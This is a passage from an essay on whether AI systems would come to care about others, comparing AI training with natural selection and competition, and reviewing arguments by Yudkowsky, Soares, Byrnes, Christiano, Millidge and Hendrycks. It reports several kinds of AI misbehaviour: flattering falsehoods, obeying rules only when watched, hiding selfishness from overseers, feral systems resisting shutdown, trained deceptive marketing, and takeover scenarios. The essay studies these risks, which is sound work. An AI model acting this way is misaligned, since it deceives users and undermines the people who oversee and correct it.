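Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that humans might easily never have developed universal concern. They say Christianity was important in ending most slavery because it taught that God had made all humans and that they were equal in the eyes of Heaven. The same belief may have helped Christianity spread, since Christians who cared about the souls of distant people sent missionaries to convert them. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that moral development was more fragile than they would like, and that humans might not have reached universalism by another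 route. They also say nobody yet knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a religion that supports it.

Henrich and colleagues found an association between world religion and fairness in their experiments, which loosely fits this view. But slaveholders also quoted the Bible, so Christian belief was not enough to end slavery. Christianity wasn't the only source of universal concern either. In the fifth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught people to care for everyone impartially, although his school died out within a few centuries. People can evidently arrive at this idea from different starting points, but it may take unusual luck for it to last and shape a society's laws.

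The number of countries that now recognise human rights makes the trend look more inevitable than it may have been. If accidents of history made a society inclusive half the time, the chance that ten societies with no contact with one another would all become inclusive would be less than one in a thousand. If nine of them copied the tenth, the chance would be one in two. Real societies have copied and pressured one another a great deal. Buchanan and Powell note that a government's access to loans, trade agreements and alliances can depend on its human rights record.

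Societies that had never met would still share the human brain, which makes people tend to wince at someone else's pain. If they all became inclusive, that would be evidence about humans, but much weaker evidence about minds in general. Soares and Yudkowsky say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us, and they think an AI is much less likely than an alien species to develop universal concern spontaneously.

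### Where the circle has narrowed

*The narrowing circle* (Branwen, 2019) questions whether the circle of moral concern has grown as much as people think. Branwen argues that it has shrunk for some beings, such as gods, the dead and animals on factory farms, and that apparent progress often depends on which examples people choose. The case of the dead is weaker than some of the others, because someone who stops making offerings to ancestors when she no longer believes they can receive them has changed her mind about the facts, and may care about others as much as before.

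People would also tend to see progress even if values changed at random. Each generation judges the past by its own values, and the further back it looks, the more time values have had to change. Earlier generations would therefore seem progressively worse, and history would look like a steady approach to the present. In the interview with Laughlin, Buchanan replies that people with many different moral outlooks accept his examples as improvements. That helps, but nearly all of those people are alive today. A safer approach is to record which beings the law protects and what happens to them, without first deciding whether the changes were good.

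By that measure, the abolition of legal slavery was a real widening. The record on animals is much worse. Laws against cruelty have spread, but people now kill tens of billions of farmed land animals a year, many of which have lived in close confinement. People have generally eaten more meat as they have become richer, which suggests that moral concern doesn't simply grow with wealth.

History shows that minds shaped by selection for narrower purposes can come to care about beings who will never repay them. Buchanan thinks the social changes behind this have so far been "sheer luck", because nobody planned them with morality in mind, but he hopes people can learn to create the right conditions deliberately. Farmed animals may be the closest precedent for humans living alongside much more powerful AI systems. These animals can't bargain with their owners or threaten them, and their owners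 profit from using them. Many people who eat them are safe, well off and fond of animals.

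## How AI training differs from natural selection

The people who came to care about strangers and animals had brains that natural selection had already equipped for sympathy and guilt. AI systems have a different origin, so the convergence argument depends on its third premise, that similar pressures will shape them. Gradient training and natural selection both act on behaviour whatever the motive behind it, but in other respects they differ:

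| | Natural selection in humans | AI training | Effect on internalized cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The model's own numbers | Less likely |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Whatever the developer scores | Depends on the score |
| How finely | Once per lifetime | On every batch of examples | Neither by itself |
| Who the partners are | Relatives, allies and rivals of similar power | Often nobody, otherwise graders, users or other models | Less likely |
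| Once the agent is clever | Genes change too slowly to keep up | Training continues | Less likely where kindness lowers the score |

### Room for exceptions

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human honesty and friendship partly result from the small size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A handful of genes can't contain a complete guide to when lying is safe, so genes that made people into real friends were a simpler way to make them look like good friends.

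Suppose kindness gains an agent 1 point in each of 99 common situations and loses it 5 points in one rare situation. Always being kind earns 94 points, never being kind earns none, and being kind except in the rare situation earns 99. If genes can encode only one general disposition, selection favours kindness everywhere. A large network can also encode the exception, so training can produce a model that is kind only where kindness gains points.

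The extra room matters only if training includes situations where making an exception raises the score. If developers test the rare situation and deduct 10 points for unkindness there, the model that makes the exception scores 89 and the consistently kind one scores 94. If the situation never comes up in training, both models get the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient training also has some bias towards simple solutions, but think this bias is much weaker than natural selection's.

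Gradient training is also more precise than natural selection, which acts on a person's total number of offspring and so lumps together the effects of everything she did in her life. This precision means that gradient training can quickly remove kindness that doesn't increase reward, but it can remove cruelty just as quickly if developers penalise it.

### Choosing what to reward

Natural selection favoured kindness only when it led to more offspring, whereas a developer can reward it directly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, therefore compares AI training to dog breeding. Over about ten thousand years with humans, dogs have developed lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and strong hormonal responses to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, though, a dog's character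 might not be safe in a very powerful AI, because a superintelligent dog might replace humans with artificial owners who loved it more and played with it more often.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than an engineer. The comparison with dogs doesn't refute this, because a breeder chooses which dogs have puppies but not how their brains work. A breeder who selects for obedience may get dogs that love people or dogs that fear punishment. Still, a developer who rewards kindness has a better chance of getting it than one who rewards only winning.

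Our ancestors also lived for years among people who could remember a betrayal, refuse to deal with a cheat and sometimes see through a lie, whereas a model often trains on problems that involve nobody else. On those problems, visible guilt and assortment can't give it any advantage. This could change if developers learned to read a model's motives from its internal numbers. They would then be like trusters who could inspect a trustee with almost no effort, and they could keep only the models that valued honesty.

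### Human text, human approval and tasks

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict human writing, rewards accurate predictions whether the writer is kind or cruel, so it doesn't reward the model for being kind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk, and they think it can likewise predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly.

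That shows prediction doesn't require kindness. But developers then use the predictor to produce behaviour, and imitating a kind person often means doing what a kind person would do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that a human would have done it in similar circumstances. Pretraining can therefore pass on some of the results of human evolution without repeating the selection that produced them. Pretraining makes cooperative behaviour much more likely, and probably makes cooperative values somewhat more likely, but it also passes on deceit and spite.

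Developers then often reward answers that people prefer. This encourages helpful answers, but also answers that only look helpful. Suppose a model gains 2 points for a flattering falsehood if the grader believes it and loses 6 if she doesn't. Training encourages the falsehood if she would catch it less than a quarter of the time. *Selective breeding* mentions assistants that agree with a distressed user's delusions, and attributes this to training that rewards them for being enjoyable to talk to. Rewarding models for pleasing people makes cooperative behaviour more likely, but it favours real concern over flattery only where graders can tell the two apart.

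In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Often there is nobody in the task to be kind to. If a model could finish 100 tasks in an hour, but only 95 if it checked whether each one would harm somebody, training would discourage checking unless the score also counted the harm. This kind of training makes internalized cooperation less likely, except where success depends on treating others well.

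The effects of these kinds of training may interact. *Selective breeding* suggests that developers may already alternate task training with character training, because task training can damage a model's character. It also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Kindness could spread from a few examples in the same way, which is one reason to study trained models directly rather than rely on analogies with dogs or early humans.

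### Other ways to do what kindness did

*Niceness is unnatural* argues that training might not produce the same values as natural selection even if it rewarded the same behaviour. Kindness helped our ancestors win trust, but Soares points out that an agent could also win it by building a long record of honesty, making its thinking easy to read, or merging with potential allies immediately.

The deposit that could replace guilt in the trust game supports his point, but such an alternative has to be available during training. A language model can't merge with its users, and they can't reliably read its thinking. It can build a record of honesty, though a record alone protects people only when the model's temptation to cheat is small.

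Soares also argues that the form kindness took in humans depended on our ancestors' surroundings and biology. An agent that adopts some of its partners' goals could adopt more or fewer of them, be more or less patient with people who let it down, and be alert to different kinds of cheating. If these traits were different, the result might not be anything humans would call kindness. Power corrupts many people, and an AI might be similarly corrupted by something that nobody knew to guard against.

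Soares uses empathy as his main example of how minds with different designs can respond differently to the same rewards. He too traces empathy to people's use of their own minds as a template for others. In an AI, several separate parts might serve the functions that pain serves in humans, and the AI's model of a person might not overlap with any of them. Soares does not claim that this proves AI systems will lack empathy.

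Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in 2025. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they imagine someone who has seen only biological arms and expects a robot arm to need soft skin and blood, though a metal arm with an electric motor needs neither. They also doubt that developers could reproduce human values by training AI systems in artificial tribes, because they think evolution would almost certainly produce something different if it started again from jellyfish, and biologists have probably not found all the causes of human kindness. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* adds that an AI that started out somewhat kind might not stay kind as it changed itself.

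These arguments give good reason to expect that AI kindness, if it arose, would differ from human kindness. They don't show how often it would arise, because they cover one route to kindness in detail without ruling out others.

### Does learning among others create concern for them?

Byrnes traces human kindness to the brain's rewards. In his account, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes, a mostly hardwired steering system sets goals and supplies the rewards that shape what a separate learning system learns. In an AI that learns from reward, a programmer writes a reward function that does the steering system's job. Gradient training may therefore be closer to a person's learning within one lifetime than to evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* draws the same contrast and calls evolution a bad analogy for how AI systems gain their abilities.

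In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes describes a drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when someone she admires thinks well of her, or when she just imagines that they do, so she can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes pairs this with Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant.

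Byrnes doesn't think an agent would acquire these drives just by learning among others. People grow up around pocket calculators and learn to use and repair them without becoming fond of them. One objection is that calculators have no interests, whereas an agent in a game where both sides can gain has to learn what its partner wants. Byrnes answers with the example of brewers and yeast. Both benefit from the relationship, but brewers can look after their yeast just because they want beer.

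The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has suggested that people who find that hurting others rarely benefits them come to see it as wrong, perhaps because moral conviction makes others trust them more. Byrnes replies that most useful behaviour never becomes a value. For example, people usually find bookmarks useful, but they'll happily go without one if the book is too fragile. Barnett accepts that people internalize only some useful rules, and thinks teaching helps determine which. Byrnes answers that people have an innate drive to win approval, which makes rules about how to treat others especially compelling to them. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that cooperation becomes a value just because it is useful.

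External rewards for good behaviour may not make an AI value that behaviour for its own sake. Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and to break them when nobody can notice.

Byrnes's argument is most convincing for agents that learn everything from reward. He expects them to have no Approval Reward unless programmers write one, which nobody yet knows how to do. A search through many reward functions might find one, as evolution did, but he thinks developers are unlikely to pay for it. Language models are different because they already imitate people who seek approval and feel sympathy. Training might strengthen whatever concern for others they picked up this way, even without a social drive in the reward function. Byrnes says he doesn't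 know whether these humanlike responses would last in more powerful language models.

Writing the drives into an AI might not be enough either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that sympathy alone could lead a powerful AI to keep everyone drugged and happy. Approval Reward might counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes, but perhaps only while people had some chance of catching it disregarding them. The AI might also sympathize with the wrong things, ignoring humans or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A good upbringing wouldn't make up for missing drives. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* calls it a tempting mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving human family is enough to make it safe.

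### How rare is a little kindness?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident that AI systems will not be kind. In an online exchange with Soares, he defined kindness as concern for what existing weak agents want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He argued that humans spend much more than a millionth, since they care a little about what cows want even though they kill cows when they gain from it.

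Tiny shares could matter if an AI controlled enormous resources. An AI that could use all of the Sun's light would give up only about half a billionth of it by leaving people the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A trillionth of the Sun's light would be less than the Earth receives, but still roughly twenty times the energy humans now use. Christiano thinks even a billionth part of kindness could be enough for humans to survive.

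Humans are the only known example of such an intelligent species, and Christiano estimates that they are at least a million times kinder than Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI to be. He therefore wants an argument that humans are exceptional. He says that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind, so humans did not choose the question because they happen to be kind themselves. This is his reply to the objection that he has picked a human peculiarity, like a love of art, and assumed that other minds share it.

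Yudkowsky listed about ten causes of human kindness, including the need to trade favours, the difficulty of keeping track of kin, and religion. Christiano argued that such a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke. Suppose a mind has a 50% chance of having each of ten causes. If it needs all ten to be kind, fewer than one mind in a thousand will be kind. If each cause produces a little kindness by itself, fewer than one in a thousand will have none. Yudkowsky's causes look more like separate contributions than parts of a single mechanism, which supports Christiano's argument. But if each cause has only a 5% chance of appearing in an AI, about 60% of AI systems will have none of them.

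Christiano also doubts that we can infer much about such small amounts of kindness from selection. A trait that reduces an animal's offspring by a millionth will spread or disappear mostly by chance, unless the population has at least several hundred thousand members. If human kindness began as a misfiring of care for kin, AI training may misfire in its own ways. The small size of the genome can't fully explain human kindness, because people can tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them. Christiano adds that models imitate humans and train in a setting where kindness to people is rewarded.

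He still gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He accepts that the arguments against AI being kind might lower the probability of kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

One argument against Christiano's view did impress him. Natural selection shaped human motives when humans were less clever, and might have removed their kindness if it had continued as they got better at calculating. Developers, by contrast, do keep training models as they become more capable. Christiano concedes that a model will eventually stop being kind if developers train it long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability. Where kindness doesn't lower the score, training doesn't select against it, though competition between AI systems could bring that pressure back.

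Soares replied that an agent can care about others' preferences in many ways, and that most of them would turn out badly for humans. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers might survive. It also isn't clear what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences. Soares doubts that humans have even a millionth of the kindness Christiano describes. He thinks that if people met a young alien species, they would rather teach it about friendship than give it what it wanted.

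Christiano answered that when ordinary people learn that someone hates their way of helping, they try another way. He argued that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human preferences to understand that people do not want it to kill them. Byrnes agrees that ordinary people think like this, but he attributes it to a drive called Approval Reward, so an AI without that drive might not think this way. Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that an AI would keep humans alive but alter them, and thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand.

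Christiano makes a good case that nobody should be nearly certain AI will lack all kindness. Soares's reply works better as an argument against relying on that kindness, because an AI that cared only slightly about humans could leave them alive in a world they would hate.

### What current models could settle

Researchers could test the argument about the genome by training small and large networks on the same games, in which lying raises the score only in rare situations. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the smaller networks should more often be honest in every situation. To test Byrnes's claim, researchers could train agents without any human text in games where both sides gain from cooperation, then pair each agent with a partner that could no longer return its help. If many agents still gave up points to help, learning alongside other agents would have produced something like concern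 for others without a social drive in the reward function.

Developers could test whether continued training reduces kindness in language models. They could save copies of a model at several points during task training, and give each copy the chance to help someone when doing so would lower its score. They could do the same with a second model whose training never penalised kindness. If Christiano's concession is right, kindness should decline in the first model but not in the second. Researchers could also help test Soares's claim about empathy by examining whether a model uses the same internal patterns to represent its own setbacks and other people's.

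No experiment of this kind could detect kindness as slight as one part in a trillion, and results from language models may not apply to systems that learn in other ways. According to the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), Byrnes accepts that the apparent niceness of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is some evidence about current language models. But he expects future AI systems to be different, with abilities that come mainly from pursuing reward rather than imitating people.

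## Competition among populations of AI systems

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but the number of copies in use changes. If customers switch from a model that refuses to deceive people to one that is good at deceiving people, deception becomes more common even though neither model has changed. Kindness that survived training because it did not lower the model's training score could still disappear this way.

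### How AI systems could evolve

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some kinds must leave more offspring than others. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that agents built on language models meet all three. The models and the prompts people give them differ. New models inherit features from old ones, and one agent can pass a strategy to another in conversation. People keep the agents that work well and drop the rest.

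Developers select among AI systems when they decide which trained versions to release and which older ones to withdraw. Customers select when they pay for one system rather than another, or copy a successful competitor's prompt. AI systems can also select, as when an agent delegates parts of a job to other agents. Developers, customers and AI systems may favour different traits. A developer may worry about lawsuits while a customer looks at the price, and an AI agent that prefers AI-written text might choose others that write that way.

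How much selection changes the values of AI systems also depends on what people copy. A company that replaces one model with another may get a system with different values. A company that only copies a competitor's prompt keeps the same model, though the prompt may bring out different traits in it. Copying a single strategy, such as always opening with a low offer, changes even less.

Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose 1% of agents run a ruthless model, and in each round of selection its numbers grow 5% more than those of its rivals. It will make up half the population after about 94 rounds. That takes almost eight years if customers reconsider their choice of model once a month, but three months if a program reassigns the work every day.

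### Could competition produce kindness again?

Many people fear that competition among AI systems would eliminate everything except the drive to survive and multiply. An agent that spends resources on beauty or friendship would fall behind one that spends them on growth. Millidge takes this fear from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, and replies that living things have always faced such competition. Plankton compete for sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Similarly, if most companies used a negotiating model that bluffed, a model good at calling bluffs would win customers.

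Competition can preserve variety among plankton without making them kind, so Millidge relies on human evolution to argue that it can also produce kindness. People who joined together could defeat people who fought alone, but a group lasted only if it could stop its members from cheating. He thinks affection, anger and envy evolved to hold groups together, with envy making people resist anyone who was becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Since many other mammals have similar drives, he suspects that competition among AI systems could produce something similar.

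He lists six conditions for this, and gives several reasons why AI systems might not meet them:

| Condition | Why it matters | What could go wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | Weaker agents can unite against a stronger one | One system becomes stronger than all the others combined |
| Positive-sum dealings | Both sides can gain from trade | Agents that each want only one thing have little to trade |
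| A need to prevent cheating | Anger and honesty are useful | Agents read one another's minds, so nobody can cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Probably little, since AI systems may remember better than people |
| Communication | Agents can make agreements | Agents communicate so well that they merge |
| Limited computation | Simple moral rules save effort | Agents can calculate when to cheat in every case |

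Power need not be exactly equal. If ten agents have a strength of 1 each and another has a strength of 4, the strong one can beat any single opponent but loses to any five together. Millidge emphasises this difference between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. But the weaker agents need allies who add strength, and if a human adds only 0.01, these agents lose almost nothing by leaving humans out.

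Millidge regards moral rules as shortcuts. "Do not steal" saves people from working out whether each theft would succeed, much as Bear and Rand's agents cooperated by default to avoid the effort of deliberating. An AI that could easily do the calculation would not need the rule. Its cooperation might still last, since the best time to cheat might never come, but Millidge accepts that the AI would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

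Whether mind-reading favors a conscience depends on what agents can read. If they can check one another's plans before each deal, an agent without a conscience can prove that it intends to cooperate this time, so a conscience brings no advantage. If they can read only lasting motives, a conscience becomes more valuable. In the trust game, the guilt-prone share settled at 1 − k, where k was the payoff a truster gave up to inspect a trustee, so the share is 99% at k = 0.01. Perfect monitoring could therefore make a conscience either almost universal or unnecessary, and Millidge thinks the second outcome might be a good thing.

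Merging would remove the need for trust. An AI that wants paper clips and one that wants staples could combine into a single system that makes both, in proportions that reflect their bargaining power. Millidge thinks such systems might grow far larger than human empires, because an AI could send out copies of itself, whereas a pharaoh had to send generals who might rebel. Everything might eventually merge into one mind, which would end the competition that was supposed to produce kindness. Even then, part of that mind might start multiplying for its own benefit, as cancer cells do.

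Agents therefore need to communicate and calculate well enough to cooperate, but if they do either too well, they may no longer need anything like human values. Humans have stayed within this range of ability for a very long time, but AI systems that keep improving might pass through it before competition has much effect on their values.

Cooperation among AI systems might also exclude humans. One commenter on Millidge's talk compares a society of cooperating AI systems to corporations, which keep agreements and have reputations, but says a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another points out that human kindness developed mainly among people of similar power, and that humans have treated other species much worse.

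Millidge says he has no good answer for how to protect humans in such a world. He suggests that developers make as many AI systems as possible share human values, so that these systems would unite against any hostile ones. This may be good advice, but it gives competition a smaller role than it had in human evolution, because competition would only have to preserve kindness that developers had already created.

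### The case for expecting selfish AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks drew a much darker conclusion from evolution. Boudry and Friederich summarise and reply to his argument in *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions, and he argues that selection usually favours selfishness. He thinks the main exceptions, kinship and reciprocity, are unlikely to protect humans from systems that surpass them at everything. He also expects companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and he expects those systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by morality.

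Suppose a company can choose between two AI sales agents. One never lies, while the other lies whenever it expects to gain. The second agent finds ten chances a month to make 3 units of money by lying. If customers catch one lie in twenty, and each exposure loses the company 20 units, the average loss per lie is 1 unit. Each lie then makes an average of 2 units after losses, so the second agent earns 20 units more per month. A company that looks only at earnings will choose it, even if nobody there wants a liar.

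If each exposure cost the company 100 instead, a lie would lose it 5 on average. The second agent would stop lying, and the two agents would earn the same. A heavier penalty can therefore remove the advantage of dishonesty without giving any advantage to an agent that values honesty.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but these conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. Unlike wild organisms, which inherit their traits from one or two parents, AI systems can include features that companies borrow from competitors. Engineers can also redesign a system in one large step. Most importantly, people who can plan ahead decide which systems to keep.

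Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich note that most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. By contrast, people decided to build and release GPT-5, and could have decided not to. GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models.

When people control which AI systems multiply, selection may favour systems that help people. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve people slightly better to multiply generation after generation. In that case, humans could benefit from selection without being an AI's relatives or trading partners, because their approval would determine which systems survived.

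Boudry and Friederich add that competition sometimes makes products safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But passengers want airlines to be safe because they are on the plane themselves. A company that uses a dishonest sales agent profits from lies told to other people, and may never find out about the lies. Selection by customers protects outsiders from harm only if customers care about them or the law makes customers liable for it.

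An AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain how selfishness arose. But hiding could explain how selfishness spread after a few selfish systems arose by accident, if people judged them only by appearances. Boudry and Friederich also see no compelling reason to think designers would miss a gradual increase in selfishness over many generations. Whether designers would notice depends on how well they can inspect motives, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that current systems are largely opaque.

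They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for killing as people have bred dogs for fighting. They agree with Hendrycks about "feral" AI systems, which would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. Selection among these could favour systems that resisted being switched off. Very capable systems might instead design their own successors, in which case the traits that spread would depend on those systems' goals.

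Their reply refutes the claim that competition makes selfishness the default, but it is less reassuring when buyers profit from harm to others or cannot tell what they are buying.

### What good values cost a competitor

One commenter on Millidge's talk uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's phrase "Deep Atheism" for the view that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Good values could still survive competition if they did not put those who hold them at a disadvantage.

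Some of the damage from competition has little to do with whose values are better. In an arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither becomes safer, so even two ruthless agents would gain by agreeing to stop. A harder problem arises when good values put an agent at a disadvantage even though everyone can make binding agreements.

A kind agent might avoid this disadvantage by gaining resources exactly as a ruthless rival does, then using them to help others once it is secure. But an agent that refuses to lie cannot use a rival's deceptive methods, and one that protects humans must use resources to keep them fed and safe in the meantime. Agreements may not help against a rival that values growth for its own sake, because there may be nothing it would accept in exchange for growing more slowly.

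Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources, and every unit they reinvest becomes 1.1 units in the next round. One spends 2% of its resources on people each round and the other spends nothing. After 50 rounds, the generous system has about 36% as much as its rival, and after 200 it has less than 2%. Falling behind does not by itself eliminate the generous system, which after 50 rounds has about 43 times the resources it started with. But the rival could use its lead to take those resources.

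A system that spent only a millionth of its resources on people would be 0.005% behind after 50 rounds. The slight kindness that Christiano discussed could therefore survive competition that would leave a generous system far behind. But this assumes the kindness requires only resources. Even a slight concern for people could be a serious handicap if it ruled out a strategy that the rival was willing to use.

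### Experiments that select strategies

In the experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, 12 agents running on the same language model each started with 10 units and wrote a strategy. They met in pairs over 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give units to the other, who received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how a recipient had behaved recently. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations.

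Since no partner could repay a gift directly, generosity had to pay through reputation. A policy of giving only to agents with good records can hold out against those who never give when

qb > c,

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Here b is twice c, so q has to be above one half.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, and earned even more when they could spend resources to punish others. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash earned less, and those on GPT-4o earned the least and became increasingly distrustful. Results also varied between runs with the same model. All three models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the ranking.

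Selection in this experiment acted on written strategies. The models never changed, and every agent had instructions to maximise its own units. The results show that instrumental cooperation can spread through imitation, but not that any agent came to value generosity. Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledge that selection might not explain the trend, because Claude might have written more generous strategies with each revision regardless of which agents had survived.

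Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned these into programs and simulated their evolution. Selection again acted on strategies, but this time no model saw how its strategy had performed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), cooperative strategies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominated under most conditions. The paper also raises the possibility that better reasoning will make aggressive strategies more effective.

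*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates selection by users. Each user chooses a model and a general attitude for it to follow, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. With the "Collective" attitude, Gemini's strategies were less cooperative than those of Claude or GPT in all three games. A user who switched models to earn more could therefore end up with a less cooperative agent without intending to. The study did not test whether the models valued cooperation, so it shows selection only among strategies.

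Selection also depends on how many groups' results users look at when they judge success. If they look at only a few, a cooperative strategy can spread because it happened to meet other cooperators. Averaging over many groups removes that luck and favours whichever strategy does best against randomly chosen partners.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a society that shares a renewable resource. Suppose ten agents share a lake with 60 fish, and the R fish left after each harvest grow in number by 0.4R(1 − R/100). If each agent takes one fish, the lake returns to 60 every time. If one agent takes two, it gains an extra fish, and the lake still recovers to about 59. But if everyone takes two each time, too few fish are left for a fifth harvest.

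In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, language-model agents saw their own and others' results but did not know the formula for their payoffs. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they voted on a norm for the group. Societies started out either altruistic or selfish, with either plentiful or scarce resources. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. The agents adjusted their strategies after reading about other agents' results, rather than copying those agents' strategies directly. The experiment therefore changed the agents' strategies and the group's norm, but not the values the models had acquired in training.

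### Experiments that select prompts and change models

Agents in these experiments could often work out that cooperation would benefit them. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, removed that possibility. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different prompts and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know that they could go bankrupt. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt.

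Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent broke even only if it was right 80% of the time. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, a short piece of text, that they wrote. As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed and copied agents at random. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

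| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The market that charged for tokens favoured agents that wrote less, and those agents also reasoned less and made more mistakes. The mistakes themselves brought no advantage, because the market paid the same for right and wrong answers. Kindness could disappear in the same way. If an agent needs 50 extra tokens to check whether its plan would hurt anyone, a market that charges for tokens will favour agents that skip the check, even if every customer would prefer them to make it.

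Selection acted only on prompts, so the model's values did not change. Accuracy also appeared to rise in the control group, which had no selection. That rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting alone may have tended to improve the prompts. Without the control group, readers could have credited selection with the whole rise to 94%.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These changes occurred even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

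This is evidence against relying on Domingos's prediction when audiences can't easily check what they hear. The models became better at winning approval but not at serving the people who gave it. Training changed dispositions that the models could carry into other tasks, so it came closer to selecting values than the experiments with prompts did, though the models may have learned to deceive only as a way of winning.

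Models' behaviour can also change when developers release new versions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The rise in Google's models suggests that competition between developers isn't pushing every model towards selfishness. Few customers choose a model for how it plays these games, so both changes may be side effects of selection for something else, like the fall in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens.

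## Whether a reflective agent would keep values that no longer pay

In all of these experiments, someone outside the model changed its strategy, prompt or parameters. A more capable AI system might be able to inspect and rewrite its own motives. Suppose it came to value cooperation during training, but later became so powerful that it no longer gained anything by cooperating. The fourth premise of the convergence argument is that the value would survive. This requires reflective stability, which means that the agent would keep the value after examining it, even if it could change it.

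### Judging a change by present values

The usual argument that an agent's values would stay stable comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. A later transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now wants, so it has a strong reason to protect its present goal.

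Bostrom made the same argument in 2012, but only for final goals. Agents routinely drop a subgoal when it stops being useful, so the argument gives no reason to expect instrumental cooperation to last.

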